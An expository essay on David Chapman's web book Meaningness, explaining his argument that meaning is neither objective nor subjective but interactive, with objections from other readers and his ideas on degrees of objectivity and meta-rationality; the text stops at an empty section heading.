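# David Chapman's argument that meaning is neither objective nor subjective

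## David Chapman, his book Meaningness and its main terms

*Meaningness* is David Chapman's online book about the kind of meaning people have in mind when they call an event, a job or a whole life meaningful. Chapman rejects two familiar accounts of it. The first is that meaning is objective: it belongs to things themselves, or God or nature laid it down, and people can only find it or miss it. The second is that meaning is subjective, so each mind makes its own. He also rejects the conclusion people often draw when neither account satisfies them, that nothing means anything. He holds that meaning exists in the interaction between people and their circumstances, and that it is real but never perfectly definite. He states this view in a small vocabulary of invented terms and ordinary words used in unusual senses. Readers who take his "existentialism" or "materialism" in the usual sense will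 misread him.

### An unfinished book

Chapman came to the subject from outside philosophy. On the front page of his site, he lists a first degree in mathematics, a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT, and a biotech informatics company that he founded, ran and sold. He says none of this qualifies him to write the book, though it may explain his lack of interest in theories that need the world to be very different from how it appears. His earlier book, *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, is a lightly revised version of his doctoral thesis. In *Meaning lost or muddled by metaphysics* (2026), a recorded conversation with Andrew Conner, he says the thesis dealt with how anyone who takes in far more information than they can use picks out what is relevant to the situation at hand. He has also written web books on the dangers of AI and on meta-rationality, which is skill in fitting formal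 reasoning to contexts and purposes.

Chapman began *Meaningness* about 25 years ago and worked out most of its ideas during six months in Bristol. A first draft dates from 2007. Since about 2010 he has put the book on the web page by page. Most pages are undated, but readers' comments give each a minimum age. Comments on the *Preview*, the short introduction to eternalism and nihilism, go back to at least October 2010, and comments on *Nebulosity* to December 2010. Readers were discussing *What is meaningness?* by May 2013 and *Rumcake and rainbows*, the page with his main argument, by June 2017. He wrote a long page on non-religious forms of eternalism in 2021.

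Large parts of *Meaningness* are still missing. In the 2026 conversation, Chapman said that 10% of the book was online. He said he still agrees with the published part, but that it leaves out more than 15 years of further thinking. Some pages, such as *Fortress eternalism*, open with a warning that they may be placeholders in the outline. When a reader complained in June 2015 of finding no compelling case against existentialism, Chapman replied that he had not written that analysis yet. This gap matters because existentialism is one of the three positions he has to refute.

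### What the word covers

Chapman coined "meaningness" because he knew of no name for the topic. *Meaningness* defines the word as the quality of being meaningful, meaningless or both. Chapman is concerned with the sense in which people call something "deeply meaningful" or "pretty meaningless", not with the meaning of symbols such as words and road signs. He hopes to help with practical questions about what to do with one's life, how ethical to be, and whether one has a special destiny. He calls the areas in which such questions come up the dimensions of meaningness. They include purpose, value, ethics, sacredness and selfhood.

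Chapman says that meaningness concerns the same subject as the phrase "the meaning of life", but he doesn't think life has one definite meaning for anyone to discover. He avoids the noun "meaning" where he can because he thinks it suggests that a meaningful thing must have one specific meaning. He treats the suffix "-ness" as a constant reminder that his subject is indefinite, uncertain and ambiguous. He also uses "meaningness" for the study of this quality and for the attitude he recommends toward it, which can confuse a newcomer because one term names both the question and his answer.

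### Stances

The glossary of *Meaningness* defines a stance as a basic attitude toward meaningness or one of its dimensions. Chapman contrasts stances with systems (religions, philosophies, political ideologies and psychological frameworks), which make explicit claims and offer reasons for them. A person may profess a system for decades, but according to *Adopting, committing, accomplishing, wavering, appropriating*, people often hold a stance for only seconds or minutes, mostly without noticing. Someone who turns down volunteer work with the thought "what's in it for me?" has momentarily adopted the stance Chapman calls materialism, even if their church teaches the opposite. In this stance, only mundane purposes such as money, sex, power and fame count.

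A person can also change systems while keeping the same stance. In his 2021 page on non-religious eternalism, Chapman describes people who grow up Christian, switch to militant atheism or passionate communism, and perhaps switch again, while always assuming that everything must have some definite meaning.

That assumption is eternalism. In *Eternalism*, the opening page of the chapter on the subject, Chapman defines it as the stance that everything has a fixed, clear-cut meaning. Many eternalists name God as the source of these fixed meanings, but the source can also be Fate, Reason, Progress or Science. Chapman calls any such source an "eternal ordering principle" or "Cosmic Plan". People can also adopt the stance without a theory. His everyday example is the idealized romance on kitschy postcards, and he reports falling into the stance himself during a run of good luck in a casino.

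Nihilism is the stance that nothing means anything. Chapman is interested in the small, passing version, which he calls "nihilizing" and defines as refusing to see an obvious meaning. In *Meaningfulness and meaninglessness* he describes two strangers on a busy sidewalk who catch each other's eye, walk on, and then both turn to look back. He says the moment is meaningful even if neither knows yet what it will mean, and that an attentive bystander could see that it is. A stranger who decided a second later that it was nothing, since nothing really means anything, would be nihilizing.

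Atheism and "miserabilism" are easy to confuse with nihilism. Atheism is disbelief in gods, and an atheist may find plenty of things meaningful. Miserabilism is Chapman's name for the stance that everything is awful, which isn't nihilism because awfulness is itself a meaning. He also separates full-strength nihilism from a "lite" version, which grants that some things are slightly meaningful but in a trivial or defective way. After reading several dozen academic books on nihilism, he concluded in *The uncanny absence of nihil –ism* that it has no worked-out doctrine or real school of followers, and that it is more a psychological phenomenon than a philosophical one.

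Chapman uses "existentialism" to mean the stance that meanings are subjective, usually with the addition that each individual can and should choose their own. The philosophical movement of that name is much broader. On balance, Chapman counts Nietzsche as an existentialist in his sense because Nietzsche urged courageous individuals to create original values in defiance of society. As an everyday example, Chapman gives a satirical scene in a therapist's office. The client wants to know what something actually means, but the therapist keeps asking what it means to the client, as if there were nothing further to find out.

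According to *Meaning and meaninglessness*, eternalists and nihilists agree that a meaning must be objective to be real, but disagree over whether any such meanings exist. Existentialists drop the requirement. In the 2026 conversation, Chapman instead described the eternalist as someone who thinks meanings must be perfectly definite, and the nihilist as someone who notices that they aren't and infers that they don't exist. Objectivity and definiteness are separate demands, since a private meaning could be perfectly definite and a public one could be vague. Chapman's eternalist makes both demands, so it helps to keep track of which one a given argument addresses.

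### Nebulosity, pattern and the complete stance

Nebulosity is Chapman's word for the vagueness he finds in meanings and, according to the glossary, in all phenomena. The word means cloud-likeness, and *Nebulosity* explains it by describing actual clouds. A cloud can look solid from a distance but be thin fog close up. It may have no exact edge and no exact moment when it stops existing, and sometimes nobody could say whether a patch of sky holds one cloud or two. Songs that meant a great deal to Chapman at fifteen now mean almost nothing to him, and he could not identify where in the music their meaning had been.

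In philosophical terms, Chapman is claiming that the vagueness is ontological (a feature of how things are), not epistemological (a limit on what we know). When two people disagree about what something means, one of them may be wrong, but he thinks there is often no exact fact that either is missing. Chapman gives no precise definition of the term. He believes a rigorous one is possible but would be highly technical, and he told a commenter in 2010 that he would be happier with "a straightforward, no-nonsense, engineer's definition".

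Pattern, the other half, is the regularity, causality, distinctness and form that make things intelligible. Food shows both halves. People and cultures differ somewhat on which dishes count as fancy, and no rule settles the borderline cases. But some dishes are fancy enough that nearly everyone agrees they are, so a host can plan a dinner on that basis.

Chapman uses these two words to explain what he thinks goes wrong in the stances he rejects, which he calls confused stances. People find nebulosity unwelcome and try to get rid of it in one of two ways. Eternalists use fixation, which means treating a pattern as more certain and definite than it is. Nihilists use denial, which means refusing to admit that some kind of meaning exists or matters.

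*Meaningness* describes the complete stance as allowing nebulosity together with pattern, and says it is complete because it involves "declining to use any general rule for discarding possibilities of meaning or meaninglessness". A person in this stance treats a bus that left two minutes late as pretty much meaningless and a death in the family as highly meaningful, and can leave open how much last week's odd conversation with a neighbour meant. Chapman thinks nearly everyone gets along this way in ordinary circumstances. He distinguishes the stance from compromises in which some things have perfectly definite meanings and the rest have none. He calls those compromises "muddled middles" and considers them confused, because they keep the idea that a meaning must be definite or absent.

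There are also complete stances in the plural, one for each dimension. The glossary pairs them with the confused stances they resolve:

| Dimension | Opposed confused stances | Complete stance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission (only higher, transcendent purposes count); materialism (only mundane ones do) | Enjoyable usefulness |
| Ethics | Ethical eternalism (there is a fixed code); ethical nihilism (ethics has no real claim on us) | Ethical responsiveness |
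| Personal worth | Specialness (the Cosmic Plan gives me a distinct value); ordinariness (no one is better than anyone else) | Nobility: using one's capacities on behalf of others |
| Connection | Monism (all is one); dualism (everything is clearly separate) | Participation |

### Buddhist sources

Chapman describes himself as "somewhat reluctantly, a Buddhist", of an odd sort, and says that this sort of Buddhism shares central themes with *Meaningness*. The Buddhist influence is clearest in the opposition between eternalism and nihilism. He says in the 2026 conversation that "eternalism" is a term from Buddhism, where the idea of a third view that avoids two opposite errors has a long history. *What are the Meanings of "Emptiness" in Mahāyāna Buddhism?* (Jones, 2021) describes how Madhyamaka, an influential Buddhist school, treats emptiness as a middle position between the mistaken views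 that things exist just as we commonly perceive them and that they are complete fictions.

Nebulosity also has Buddhist roots. Chapman says a strict definition would be very technical, and he refers readers to a separate page on nebulosity and "emptiness" for the reasons. His gloss on pattern includes the word "form", which Buddhist texts traditionally pair with emptiness. Kate Gowen, the first reader to comment on the nebulosity page, brought up the interplay of the two. But nebulosity is not a translation of the Madhyamaka doctrine. In a 2014 comment, Chapman called the Madhyamaka account of emptiness "useless" and doubted that it was about anything. He kept Buddhism's layout of the problem, but he doesn't ask anyone to accept his view on Buddhist authority.

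### How a person slides between stances

Chapman says in the *Preview* that people commonly switch between eternalism and nihilism several times within a few minutes. The switches follow regular patterns. As one stance becomes untenable, disappointment with it makes the promise of another attractive. An imaginary schoolteacher might switch in this way while deciding whether to accept an offer from a software company at twice her salary.

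On Sunday evening she feels sure that she was meant to teach. This is mission, the stance that only one's own higher purpose is truly meaningful, which Chapman regards as closely allied with eternalism. On Monday half the class hands in no homework, and she loses her sense of a calling. Teaching now looks like badly paid work, and the sensible thing is to take the money. She has moved to materialism. That evening she goes to a colleague's retirement party, where hardly anyone can recall what he did in 35 years, and she thinks that in a century no one will care what she earned or whom she taught. Now neither job seems to matter, which is nihilism. On the way home she decides that if nobody has settled what her work means, she will settle it herself, as Chapman's existentialist does. But her only reason for choosing one meaning over the other is that she chose it, and by bedtime the choice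 feels arbitrary. Chapman holds that existentialism collapses into nihilism in this way whenever someone seriously attempts it. A grateful letter from a former pupil could return her to mission.

She changed stances because of a dull lesson and a sad party, and she never refuted the stance she was leaving. If a friend had asked about her beliefs, she would probably have described them the same way each time. This is why Chapman spends more effort on the emotional appeal of stances than on the doctrines that go with them.

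His alternative for purpose is enjoyable usefulness, which he describes in the chapter *Purpose*. The chapter still has its 2007 text, with a notice that it is outdated. He proposes replacing the question "what am I supposed to do" with "what can I do now to ..." The teacher would then consider both the salary and the pupils. How much each counted would depend on her debts, the school, what the software is for and how much she likes the work. She could not weigh them exactly, and she might still take either job.

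## The argument that meaning is interactive, premise by premise

On Chapman's account, the schoolteacher keeps changing her mind because she takes it for granted that the meaning of her work must be either a fact about teaching or a fact about her. When she can't find it in either place, she concludes that there isn't any. Chapman argues against this assumption in *Rumcake and rainbows*, the central page of *Meaningness*. He starts from three claims that he takes to be true:

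1. Meanings are not objective.
2. Meanings are not subjective.
3. Meanings exist.

The three claims conflict only if we assume that whatever exists must be objective or subjective. On that assumption, any two of them rule out the third. Eternalists think meanings exist and are not subjective, and infer that they are objective. Existentialists think meanings exist and are not objective, and infer that they are subjective. Nihilists think meanings are neither objective nor subjective, and infer that there are none. Chapman keeps all three claims and rejects the assumption.

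He traces the addition to a misleading physical picture. A marble is either in the jar or out of it, and people imagine meanings as similar objects that must be either inside a head or outside one. He thinks reflections, mirages and rainbows are better models for meaning, because they have no definite location. He also offers two comparisons, which support slightly different conclusions. Kumquats are neither just nor unjust, because justice doesn't apply to fruit. A shape that is neither triangular nor square may be oval. If meanings are like the kumquat, it makes no sense to call them objective or subjective. If they are like the oval, the question makes sense, but the right answer is a third one, "interactive". Most of what Chapman says elsewhere fits the oval comparison.

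In his April 2026 conversation with Andrew Conner, Chapman instead blames the idea, which he attributes to Plato, that real things are perfectly definite. On that view, an actual salt shaker is a poor approximation to an ideal one in heaven, and a vague meaning isn't real. This may explain why nihilism attracts people, but it gives no reason to reject a subjectivism that accepts vague meanings.

### Looking for the purpose in a pot

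Most people treat purposes as belonging to things. Pots are for cooking, wheat is for eating, and stomachs are for digesting. Chapman agrees that this view is simple and mostly works, but it has trouble explaining how the purposes got there. A potter might give a pot its purpose, but no human made wheat, so God has to supply the purposes of natural things. The view also has trouble explaining where in the pot the purpose is. If it were in one spot, like the jelly in a doughnut, breaking the pot open ought to reveal it. If it pervaded the whole pot, like rum in a sponge cake, we would need to know what it is made of and how the potter got it in. Chapman also asks whether a pot's inherent purpose would change if its owner only ever kept marbles in it. He concludes that there is nowhere inside physical objects for meanings to be.

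These questions are a problem for anyone who thinks of purpose as an ingredient. A realist can make the weaker claim that some statements about what is meaningful are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Few people would call it a matter of opinion that seven is prime, even though nobody can find that out by cutting something open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026) describes objectivism in roughly this way. When objectivists say that some activities are worthwhile in themselves, they mean that the worth doesn't depend merely on someone's wanting or approving of them. They usually cite morality, enquiry and creativity as activities that give life meaning, and trimming toenails and eating snow as activities that don't. Chapman's search inside the pot is not evidence for or against their view.

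The same entry contains a stronger argument for his first claim. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that there is no good reason to believe in them. But Mackie also thought that people claim objectivity when they make ordinary value judgements, which makes those judgements false. To use this argument, Chapman would have to explain why everyday judgements of meaning aren't false for the same reason.

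### Disagreement and choice

Chapman objects to locating the pot's purpose in the potter, who knows what pots are for and can tell the customers. He replies that nobody finds meanings by opening heads either, so people invented minds as immaterial jars to keep them in. He also attacks the representational theory of mind, which holds that meanings are inner representations. He compares these to the slip of paper in a fortune cookie, which is meaningful if someone can read it and its message changes that person's relation to the world. An inner slip would seem to need an inner reader, who would need slips of their own. Defenders of the theory can answer that inner representations work by affecting what people do, and that nobody has to read them.

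Chapman's main argument is that disagreement refutes every subjective account of meaning. Suppose one person thinks eating people is fine and another thinks it is wrong. If right and wrong are only their opinions, neither can give the other a reason, and they can't even begin to discuss it. A child whose parent tells him to stop biting his sister could reply that, subjectively, it is right for him to bite her.

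This works against someone who thinks that every opinion makes itself true, but most subjectivists can reply. They can point out that an argument could appeal to the cannibal's other commitments. He may love his own children, or have false beliefs about what his victims feel. They can also require more than a bare opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists versions that count only desires central to a person's identity, or only judgements that there is good reason to value something for its own sake. Other versions appeal to the attitudes of a group. Ethics is also the easiest case for Chapman. Two people who disagree about whether a song means anything may have nothing to settle, and he told a reader of *Meaningness* in 2020 that some meanings might be purely personal.

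Chapman also argues that people can't choose what things mean. In *Sartre's ghost and the corpse of God*, the *Meaningness* page on existentialism, he says that biology, society and culture constrain everyone and that most meanings are inherently social. This is a good reply to an existentialist who tells people to throw off every influence and create their own meanings, but it doesn't refute the view that meanings depend on attitudes people didn't choose. Nobody decides to dislike coriander, but the dislike is clearly subjective. Harry Frankfurt, an influential subjectivist, held that a life is meaningful to the extent that the person cares about or loves something, and people rarely choose what they love.

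### The missing proof

On the same page, Chapman promises to explain later why meanings "logically can't be subjective". In early 2026 the page was still marked unfinished, and he had not supplied the explanation. He returned to existentialism that May in *Thought soup poisoned with metaphysics* (2026), a follow-up to the Conner conversation that discusses the old distinction between a thing's essential properties, which make it the kind of thing it is, and its accidental ones, which can change. Existentialists saw that people have no essential purposes, decided that purposes must be accidental, and concluded that anyone could choose them arbitrarily. Chapman says that this is wrong and causes great suffering, and that the distinction is useful only in some contexts. This is his explanation of how existentialists went wrong, but it doesn't prove that meanings can't depend on minds.

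Readers have complained about the delay, and one on LessWrong described the book as endless hors d'oeuvres with no sign of the main course. The complaint is fair when it comes to Chapman's detailed arguments against subjectivism. In *Rumcake and rainbows* he puts them off until "later in the book", and on another page of *Meaningness* he postpones them to the next chapter.

Chapman's reasons for not hurrying to argue against subjectivism are that few of the arguments are new and that it seems plausible only as the least bad of three bad options. Someone who sees a better option should then lose interest in subjectivism without a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports him, reporting that theorists are typically drawn to subjectivism because they find the alternatives unpalatable. But it also gives positive arguments for the view. A meaningful life seems to be one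 in which a person is true to themselves, meaning often comes from absorption in an activity, and meaning is supposed to give a particular person a reason to get out of bed. Those arguments would need an answer even if there were a fourth option.

### Salt shakers and nihilists

Chapman supports the existence of meanings with everyday examples. Some have already come up, such as the strangers who both turn to look back. *Meaningness* also describes a hiker whose arm gets trapped between two rocks in the desert, and who must cut it off with a dull knife or die of thirst. The accident has no direct effect on anyone else, but the hiker faces a meaningful choice, and Chapman expects that millions of people would find the story meaningful too. In the 2026 conversation, his example is the salt shaker on the table, which he says has a meaning because people use it for shaking salt.

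In *What is David Chapman talking about when he talks about "meaning"*, a LessWrong user called SpectrumDT objects that a nihilist could accept all of this. A nihilist could agree that food feels important to a hungry person, that people have opinions about fancy food and emotional associations with it, and that a stranger who looks back is probably interested, so it might be worth going over to talk. SpectrumDT finds these observations simple and practical and can't see what they have to do with nihilism. *What is "Meaningness"* is a later dialogue between SpectrumDT and Gordon Seidoh Worley, a LessWrong writer who knows Chapman's work well. There, SpectrumDT adds that explaining where people's goals come from won't help either, because a nihilist can agree that biological and cultural evolution shaped those goals and give that as the reason they are meaningless.

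Chapman has two answers. In 2014, in the comments on *The emotional dynamics of nihilism*, he told a reader that anyone who calls the meaning of food an illusion has to explain what real meaning would be. He also asked who says that only ultimate, eternal meanings count. The challenge is fair, because a nihilist who sets a standard that nothing could meet should give an argument for it, although philosophers such as Mackie have tried to do so.

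Chapman gives the other answer in *Thought soup poisoned with metaphysics*, where he imagines an irritated critic who accuses him of playing on the ambiguity of the word "meaning". The critic says people were worried about sacredness and the meaning of life, not about salt shakers. Chapman replies that people see sacredness all the time and have learned to deny it. This will persuade those who already recognize the experience, but a doubter can accept that people have it and still ask whether anything is sacred. Chapman has told another reader that the salt shaker is only a trivial refutation of full-strength nihilism. It is enough for that purpose, but it would not have helped the teacher on her way home from the retirement party.

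### How the rainbow works

Chapman uses the rainbow to show that something can exist without being an object in the world or a thing in the head. Sunlight enters water droplets, and each droplet reflects some of it back, most strongly at an angle of about 42 degrees to the incoming rays. An observer with the sun behind them sees colour only from droplets at the right angle to their eye. Someone standing a hundred feet away gets light from different droplets, so they see the rainbow in a different place. A person who drives toward the rainbow never reaches it, because the droplets that send them coloured light change as the car moves.

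So the rainbow has no definite location. It needs the sun, the mist and an observer, but it isn't in the sun or the mist. Nor is it mental or an illusion, since a camera can take the observer's place. People can check whether there is a rainbow and will generally agree. Chapman says meanings are similar in these respects: they are physical, have no definite location, vary somewhat with the observer, and in most cases reasonable people agree about them. If one thing can have all these features, it isn't absurd to think that another can. He claims only that the analogy makes his view plausible.

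Chapman warns that meanings are unlike rainbows in nearly every other way. Someone looking at a rainbow is mostly passive and does nothing to the sun or the mist, but meanings are activities in which people and circumstances affect one another. For example, one of the strangers on the sidewalk changes the situation by turning round.

Another difference helps the subjectivist. Two people who stood in exactly the same place would see the same rainbow, but two people in neighbouring seats at a concert may disagree completely about what a song means to them. The rainbow depends on where the observer is, so a camera could take the observer's place. But the song's meaning also depends on what the listener remembers and cares about, as subjectivists have always said. In 2017, a reader of *Meaningness* suggested humour as an analogy, which is closer in this respect. A passage isn't funny until someone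 reads it, and the reader wouldn't be laughing without it. But many people would call humour subjective precisely because it depends on the reader.

Conner brings in a related idea from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who holds that relevance arises in the interaction between an agent and its surroundings and is not a property of objects. For example, a loose floorboard matters to a burglar but not to the person asleep upstairs. Chapman says he and Vervaeke work with mostly the same ideas, although he thinks Vervaeke's account of the mechanism is probably wrong.

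### Meaning on a desert island

Chapman says that meanings are interactions and that most of them are social, but he does not say that societies construct them. One commenter read him that way in 2017 and asked why there couldn't be meaning for someone alone on a desert island. Another reader, Kenny, replied that *Meaningness* describes meaning as an interaction between a person and the rest of the world, so a castaway's life could be full of meaning. Chapman had made a similar point in 2013, when he told a reader who preferred the word "intersubjective" that many things mean the same to other animals as they do to people, and that meaning also depends on inanimate circumstances. For example, a coconut matters to a starving castaway regardless of what any society thinks of coconuts.

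In the same reply, Chapman admitted that "interaction" isn't quite the right word. It suggests two separate things that affect each other, but he thinks no one can draw a hard line between a person and their environment. He kept the word because he finds "subjective" more misleading.

### The dispute over the word "subjective"

In 2018 a reader, Rob Alexander, told Chapman that most people would call the view in *Rumcake and rainbows* subjective. Individuals experience meaning in idiosyncratic ways, he said, and two people can take very different meanings from the same event. Chapman had argued that meanings are not subjective, partly because people mostly can't choose them. Alexander replied that "subjective" doesn't imply choice, and that none of the popular definitions he found online mentioned it. He predicted that Chapman's use of the word would cause a lot of unnecessary confusion.

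Chapman agreed that the usage could confuse people. In the comments on *Meaningness*, he said that "objective" and "subjective" each refer to several distinctions that don't always coincide. He gave the example of a handshake, whose meaning differs between closing a deal and meeting a friend of a friend. That meaning is objective in the sense that most reasonable observers would agree on it, but probably not in the sense of being inherent in the laws of physics. A handshake may be subjective in some respects and objective in others, so, he said, "maybe 'both' is as true as 'neither.'"

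That concession matters because the whole argument depends on "neither". In 2014 Chapman had defined a subjective meaning as one that is individual, personal and mental, and said that most meanings are mostly not like that. In 2015 he added, in another comment on *Meaningness*, that he didn't deny that subjectivity is an aspect of meaning. If "subjective" means purely private and "objective" means built into things, he is right about handshakes and many other meanings. But a person can accept this and still believe that all meanings depend partly on people's attitudes, or that some are valid whatever people think. SpectrumDT raised the same problem with Worley, who reads Chapman as saying that meaning is "not only subjective". SpectrumDT asked what is purely subjective if even taste in food isn't, and Worley answered, "Nothing." On that definition, Chapman's second claim is true of everything,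 so it doesn't distinguish meaning from anything else.

### Straw men and academic theories

A commenter in SpectrumDT's thread accused Chapman of an old rhetorical trick, in which he sets up two opposite straw men and presents himself as the only reasonable person. Worley replied that real people hold both views, often without saying so, and reveal the assumption when pressed. Some people certainly do take nihilism seriously. Melting Asphalt's *A Nihilist's Guide to Meaning*, an essay by an admirer of Chapman, says that accepting nihilism as at least intellectually plausible has mostly kept the subject from troubling its author late at night. Worley's reply also fits Chapman's interest in stances, but showing that a passing attitude is confused doesn't refute a philosopher who has worked out a careful version of it.

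The careful versions of these views don't divide as neatly as Chapman's stances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which is confined to analytic philosophy, is mostly about what makes a person's life meaningful, so it doesn't cover the meaning of salt shakers or handshakes. Few of the philosophers it covers still think that life would have no meaning at all without God or a soul. Subjectivists hold that meaning depends on an individual's goals, choices or concerns. Their opponents object that a man's life could then be meaningful because he devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, and some subjectivists accept this. The entry also mentions a view that what all human beings would agree on from a certain standpoint sets common standards of meaning. Few philosophers have adopted it, but it shows that Chapman was not alone in looking for a position between the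 objective and subjective ones.

Of these theories, Susan Wolf's hybrid view is the closest to Chapman's. She sums it up as "Meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Both think meaning requires a person and something beyond the person, but Wolf also requires that the person care about the project and that the project be truly worthwhile. Chapman thinks a life can have meanings that the person living it doesn't know about, because it also means things to others. He also has no separate standard of worth for judging the man with the hairs. He could say that the hobby doesn't mean much because it connects with very little else in the man's life or anyone else's, but he would then have to explain why some interactions count for more than others.

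## Judging meanings without a fixed system: degrees of objectivity and meta-rationality

Chapman's view must allow people to be wrong sometimes about the meaning of a job or a death, but it is hard to see how they could be if that meaning isn't objective. He rejects subjectivism because it leaves the cannibal and his critic with nothing to discuss, and his own view would have the same defect if all interactions were equally good. He takes up the problem on the Meaningness page *No objective meaning*, where he first admits that *Rumcake and rainbows* left out several important complications.

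Chapman argues that objectivity comes in degrees. A meaning is more objective the less it depends on the peculiarities of one observer, the more widely people recognise it, and the more easily they can check it publicly. People can judge claims about meaning by reasoning and evidence, much as they judge claims of fact, and find some solid and others nonsensical. Suppose the schoolteacher decides, after the missing homework, that her lessons have never meant anything to anyone. The letter from her former pupil is evidence that she is wrong, and any colleague who read it could see that too.

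### Circles of observers

Chapman suggests picturing all observers in concentric circles around yourself, with those least like you furthest out. The further out a meaning reaches, the less subjective it is. Your egocentric concerns stay near the centre, your political ideology reaches further, and moral rules that all cultures share reach further still.

Chapman doubts that any meaning is perfectly subjective or perfectly objective. A perfectly subjective meaning would be arbitrary and impossible to communicate. His nearest example is a tree he once took as sacred, for reasons he probably couldn't have explained at the time. But many cultures hold some trees sacred, especially large, ancient, solitary or oddly shaped ones, so a companion might have had some sense of what he meant. If a meaning were perfectly objective, every possible observer would have to agree on it, including, in his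 example, any monsters in the Andromeda galaxy. Elementary mathematics might meet that standard, but he can think of little else that would.

The parts of this definition can conflict. For much of history, people in many societies accepted slavery. The early abolitionists were right, but few people agreed with them. If wide recognition counted for as much as the picture of circles suggests, the abolitionists' view would have been the more subjective one. Chapman can avoid this conclusion by giving more weight to evidence. His practical advice is consistent with doing so, since he tells readers to look for their group's biases as well as their own, and to be reluctant to accept claims without justification. But he gives no rule for cases in which recognition and evidence conflict.

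### How objective is enough

Chapman thinks that how objective a meaning needs to be depends on its use, just as a potato masher is good enough if it does the job, even though it may always be possible to make a better one. No human life looks meaningful from a distant galaxy, and he says that judging one's life from there takes objectivity too far. People also don't have to settle every difference. Someone who thinks making perfect biscotti is a major purpose in life and someone who would rather write about meaning can find each other eccentric and still enjoy what the other makes.

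Chapman uses the potato masher comparison against the "lite" nihilists, who consider all meanings defective. He says that some meanings are defective, and that this is a reason to look for better ones. The comparison is less useful against someone who doubts that any purpose matters, because a cook who judges a masher by whether it mashes potatoes already wants mashed potatoes. Chapman can point out that the doubter will go on having purposes whatever she concludes, but that doesn't show that any of them are worth having.

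All this considerably softens the slogan "neither objective nor subjective". Chapman now says that objective, subjective and interactive "shade into each other", with interactive meanings filling the whole range between the two extremes. He also says that perfect objectivity is unattainable even in the hard sciences, so by "not objective" he means falling short of a standard that almost nothing meets. "Partly each, in varying proportions" would be more accurate, and it is close to what he conceded about the handshake. The softer view is easier to defend and allows for mistakes, but many moderate objectivists and subjectivists could accept it too.

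### Rationality and meta-rationality

Without a general threshold or procedure, people have to judge case by case what counts as objective enough. Chapman thinks scientists and engineers are in the same position, although they have the most powerful formal methods. He argues this in a second web book, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*. Two of its five parts were complete by mid-2020, and he has since published later chapters under the title *Meta-rationality*.

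In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, a chapter of that book, Chapman uses "rationality" more narrowly than most people do, to mean formal, systematic methods with rules that a person can write down and consciously follow. Methods can be more or less formal. Mathematical logic is very formal, a chemistry manual is fairly formal, and a to-do list is hardly formal at all. The rules are also general. If a company requires timesheets from everyone except Bertrand, its policy isn't rational in this sense, but a policy that exempts anyone out of internet range is, even if Bertrand is the only person it exempts.

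Chapman calls ordinary good sense "reasonableness". It works without formal rules in vague everyday situations that formal methods can't handle, so he doesn't consider it a crude attempt at rationality. Meta-rationality is informal judgement about how to use reasonableness and rationality in a particular case. It includes choosing, combining, adapting and inventing formal methods. An engineer is being rational when she calculates the load on a beam, and meta-rational when she asks whether the formula's assumptions hold for that beam.

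Chapman uses "rationalism" to mean exaggerated beliefs about what rationality can do. He agrees that being rational is better than being irrational and that systematic methods often work, but he denies that these methods are enough for every purpose, that any fixed criterion defines correct thinking, or that one master method guarantees the best result.

### Is there any water in the refrigerator?

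The eggplant in the title comes from a story Chapman borrows from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks and can't find any. The second explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant.

Meaningness puts this conversation in three settings. If the person asking is thirsty, the answer may be technically true but is useless and annoying. If the person is in a biochemistry lab and wants to store a chemical that traces of water would spoil, the answer could be a helpful warning, because an eggplant gives off a little water vapour. If the two have been lost in the desert and find an eggplant bush growing in a broken refrigerator, the answer may save their lives. Chapman concludes that whether "there is water in the refrigerator" is true depends on why someone wants to know.

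Chapman rejects the reply that "water" has two meanings, the chemical and the drink, and that the statement is true in one sense and false in the other, because no list of senses would be long enough. Someone might say yes because there is some weak lemonade, and whether that counts as water depends on how thirsty the other person is and what they like. In a restaurant kitchen, "the eggplant is a straw hat" can tell a waiter which customer ordered the moussaka.

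He is right that nobody could list all the senses in advance. But once the person in the lab has made clear that any water vapour matters, their purposes don't affect whether there is any. The example shows that purposes help settle which question someone is asking, while the answer depends on what is in the refrigerator. This fits Chapman's interactive account of meaning quite well, but it is a weaker claim than saying that truth itself depends on purposes.

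In *How “HIV is the cause of AIDS” is true*, Chapman (2026) makes the stronger claim about a scientific fact. He says the statement in the title is almost perfectly certain and has saved tens of millions of lives, so it isn't a subjective opinion. But he argues that scientists define HIV and AIDS partly in terms of each other, and that for some important purposes other things are the cause of AIDS. He concludes that the statement is not objectively true, only true relative to particular situations and purposes. It would be highly objective by the standard of the circles, since researchers all over the world can check the evidence, but here Chapman has gone back to using "objective" to mean "absolute".

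### Finding the rule in a Bongard problem

Chapman's simplest example of meta-rationality is the Bongard problem, a visual puzzle named after the Soviet scientist Mikhail Bongard. It shows six small pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what all the pictures on the left have in common that those on the right lack. Unlike sudoku, which gives the solver rules to apply, a Bongard problem requires the solver to find the rule. Quanta Magazine's *Bongard Problems and Scientific Discovery* compares the struggle to find the key features and ignore the distracting ones to scientific research.

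One of the puzzles in Meaningness shows boxes on the left and right containing various shapes, each with an indentation and a tiny blob attached. Most people start by checking whether the shapes on the left are rounded and the ones on the right angular, then count sides, then look at which way the indentations point, but none of this works. The solver has to stop classifying the shapes and look at where each blob is relative to the indentation. Along the outline, the blob is a little counterclockwise from the indentation in every box on the left and a little clockwise from it in every box on the right.

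After that, anyone can easily check the rule against all twelve boxes and apply it to a thirteenth. That part is rational in Chapman's sense, while finding the right features to look at is meta-rational. Until the solver has the answer, they can't be sure whether they are making progress.

Chapman expects rationalists to object that people must solve Bongard problems by some algorithm, so the process is rational after all. He replies that if people are algorithms, they are algorithms when they behave irrationally too, so being an algorithm can't be what makes thinking rational. By a "system" he means, roughly, a set of rules that would fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms and that a person could consciously follow. This reply is sensible, but it makes the distinction depend on what people can currently write down. If someone published a short, reliable procedure for finding the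 right features, solving Bongard problems would become rational rather than meta-rational.

### Rationalism as a form of eternalism

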